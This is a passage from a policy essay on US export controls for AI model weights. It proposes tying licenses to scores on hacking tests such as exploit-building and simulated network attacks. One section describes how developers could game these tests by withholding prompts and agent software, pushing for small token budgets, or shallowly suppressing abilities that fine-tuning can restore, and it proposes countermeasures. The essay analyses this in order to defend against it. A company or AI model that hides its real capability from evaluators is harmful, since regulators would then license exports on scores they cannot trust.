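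The NSA's role matters especially because the agency also breaks into foreign networks. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models it receives. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations.

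Several commentators doubt that the program is really voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that it could become an expectation that companies have to meet, and *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, called it mandatory in practice. They have a good case after June, because a company that declines a test knows BIS can send it a letter. The program therefore gets much of its force from export law, even though the order creates no penalty.

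### Who tests for missiles and battle plans?

No government or developer appears to publish a test of how much a model helps with conventional weapons or military planning. CAISI's published reports cover hacking, programming, science, mathematics and safeguards. A model that does well on the physics questions might be useful to a radar engineer, but CAISI doesn't test whether it is. The June order covers only hacking. Anthropic's promise of early access is broader, covering "areas relevant to national security". The agencies may run secret tests of other military uses.

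Developers' own rules have the same gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* quotes one that forbids a model to give serious help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. The rule doesn't mention artillery, and because it governs the model's behavior, a developer can adopt it without measuring anything. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework did call for measurements, but of capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

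The lack of a published test for ordinary military help is understandable, because AI companies worry most about small groups that could kill thousands of people, and such groups couldn't build a fighter jet with a chatbot's help. But without such a test, capability assessment can't currently replace export controls on this kind of help. Export controls also can't replace the tests for hacking.

### Ways to combine them

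BIS could write a test score into a control-list entry for model weights, as it already does with performance figures for chips. Every developer would know the rule, and even a small, efficient model would need a license if it were dangerous enough. BIS would first need a test it was willing to describe in public. It couldn't use the June order's classified threshold, because exporters would need to know the number to comply with it.

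According to the LessWrong post, Dean Ball, who has worked in the White House science office, bet that officials were keeping the process secret to hide that they couldn't agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations. That seems too pessimistic given CAISI's reports, at least for hacking, where the tests distinguish between models quite well.

BIS could make capability testing a condition of a license. It did something similar in January 2026, when it required an independent laboratory to check the specifications of chips for China. An applicant would submit test results with its application, and the license could require a new test after any major fine-tuning. The condition is easy to add where a license is already required, but most sales of EAR99 weights don't need one, so on its own it would affect very few of them.

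Mayer Brown's proposed temporary 0Y521 listing better suits a field where tests go out of date in a year, because officials would have to review the score each time the listing came up for renewal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. They were writing about domestic safety rules, but the same approach could help export regulators decide who has to be tested. BIS could require tests from every company above a certain size and exempt universities. However, a company's size is a poor reason to refuse a particular sale, so the license decision would still depend on the model and the buyer.

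### A temporary listing for hacking ability

Suppose BIS uses the 0Y521 series to control the closed weights of models that are unusually good at hacking. BIS requires two tests, based on the ones that CAISI and UK AISI gave Kimi K3 but with private tasks. In one, the model tries to turn each of 41 recent software flaws into a working attack. In the other, it attacks a simulated network 100 times. The weights need a license if the model uses at least 10 of the flaws to run code of its own choosing or completes at least 30 of the network attacks.

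Based on the July results, Kimi K3 would be well below the limit and the best American models would be above it. A limit near the best open-weight model makes sense because export licensing can't stop a foreign army from getting a capability it can download.

Ten attempts at the network would be too few. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would have about a 32 percent chance of completing three or more attacks out of ten, and so needing a license through bad luck. With 100 attempts, its chance of completing 30 or more falls to about 1 percent. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest price, $3.48 per million tokens, that would cost about $35,000. Testing a leading American model might cost several times as much, which is still very little compared with the cost of training it.

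CAISI would run the tests or approve private laboratories to do so. It has the experience, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI and decides on export licenses. In a NIST statement on CAISI's first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". A foreign partner such as UK AISI could repeat some tests, which would make the results more credible to companies and allies.

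If Heron succeeds on 14 of the 41 targets and completes 22 of the 100 network attacks, its score on the targets means its weights need a license. BIS could then approve the sale to the German bank on condition that the bank keeps the weights on secure servers, and refuse the sale to the Shanghai freight company. The rules on military intelligence would apply as before, even to models that scored zero.

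BIS would soon have to change the limit. If Zhipu's newest open-weight model really does build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a limit based on Kimi K3 would have become too low within about two months.

### Gaming the test and contesting the result

Developers normally want high scores, but here a company would benefit from a low one. The simplest way to get one is to withhold its best prompts and agent software during the test and give them to the customer afterwards. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The company could also argue for a small token budget, which would hide what the model can do with more tokens. BIS could require the company to disclose all such material and sign a statement that it had. Lying to BIS can void a license and lead to prosecution, so export law would make the test more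 reliable than a voluntary one.

A company could also train the model to refuse. In its capability tests, CAISI had the American models' outer safeguards switched off but left in place the refusals that developers train into the model. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but a buyer who has the weights can remove those refusals, so for this listing the testers would have to remove them before testing.

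It is harder to judge a developer that weakens the model itself. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately limited the upgraded model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a company does this thoroughly, the control has worked. But if a buyer can restore the ability with a week of fine-tuning, a low score on a capability test means little. Testers could spend a fixed sum trying to restore it, perhaps as much as a small hacking unit could afford, and use whichever score is higher.

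A company could reasonably dispute its model's result on several grounds. Scores vary with the test setup. In two reports that July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and then 24 percent on ExploitBench. A difference of that size could decide whether a model just above the limit needs a license, so BIS should allow a second test. The company could also point out that its model would have ranked lower on a different hacking test, or show, as Anthropic did in June, that weaker models can do the same things.

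A company can't easily dispute its model's score if the tasks are secret, because it can't check whether one was broken or unfair. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. BIS couldn't publish the tasks without spoiling them, but it could show the model's full record to a cleared expert the company chooses. The June order gives companies no enforceable rights, so BIS would have to write the second test, the expert review and a deadline into the listing itself. Even then, a company that wants to ship next month may get there faster by applying for the license than by disputing the score.
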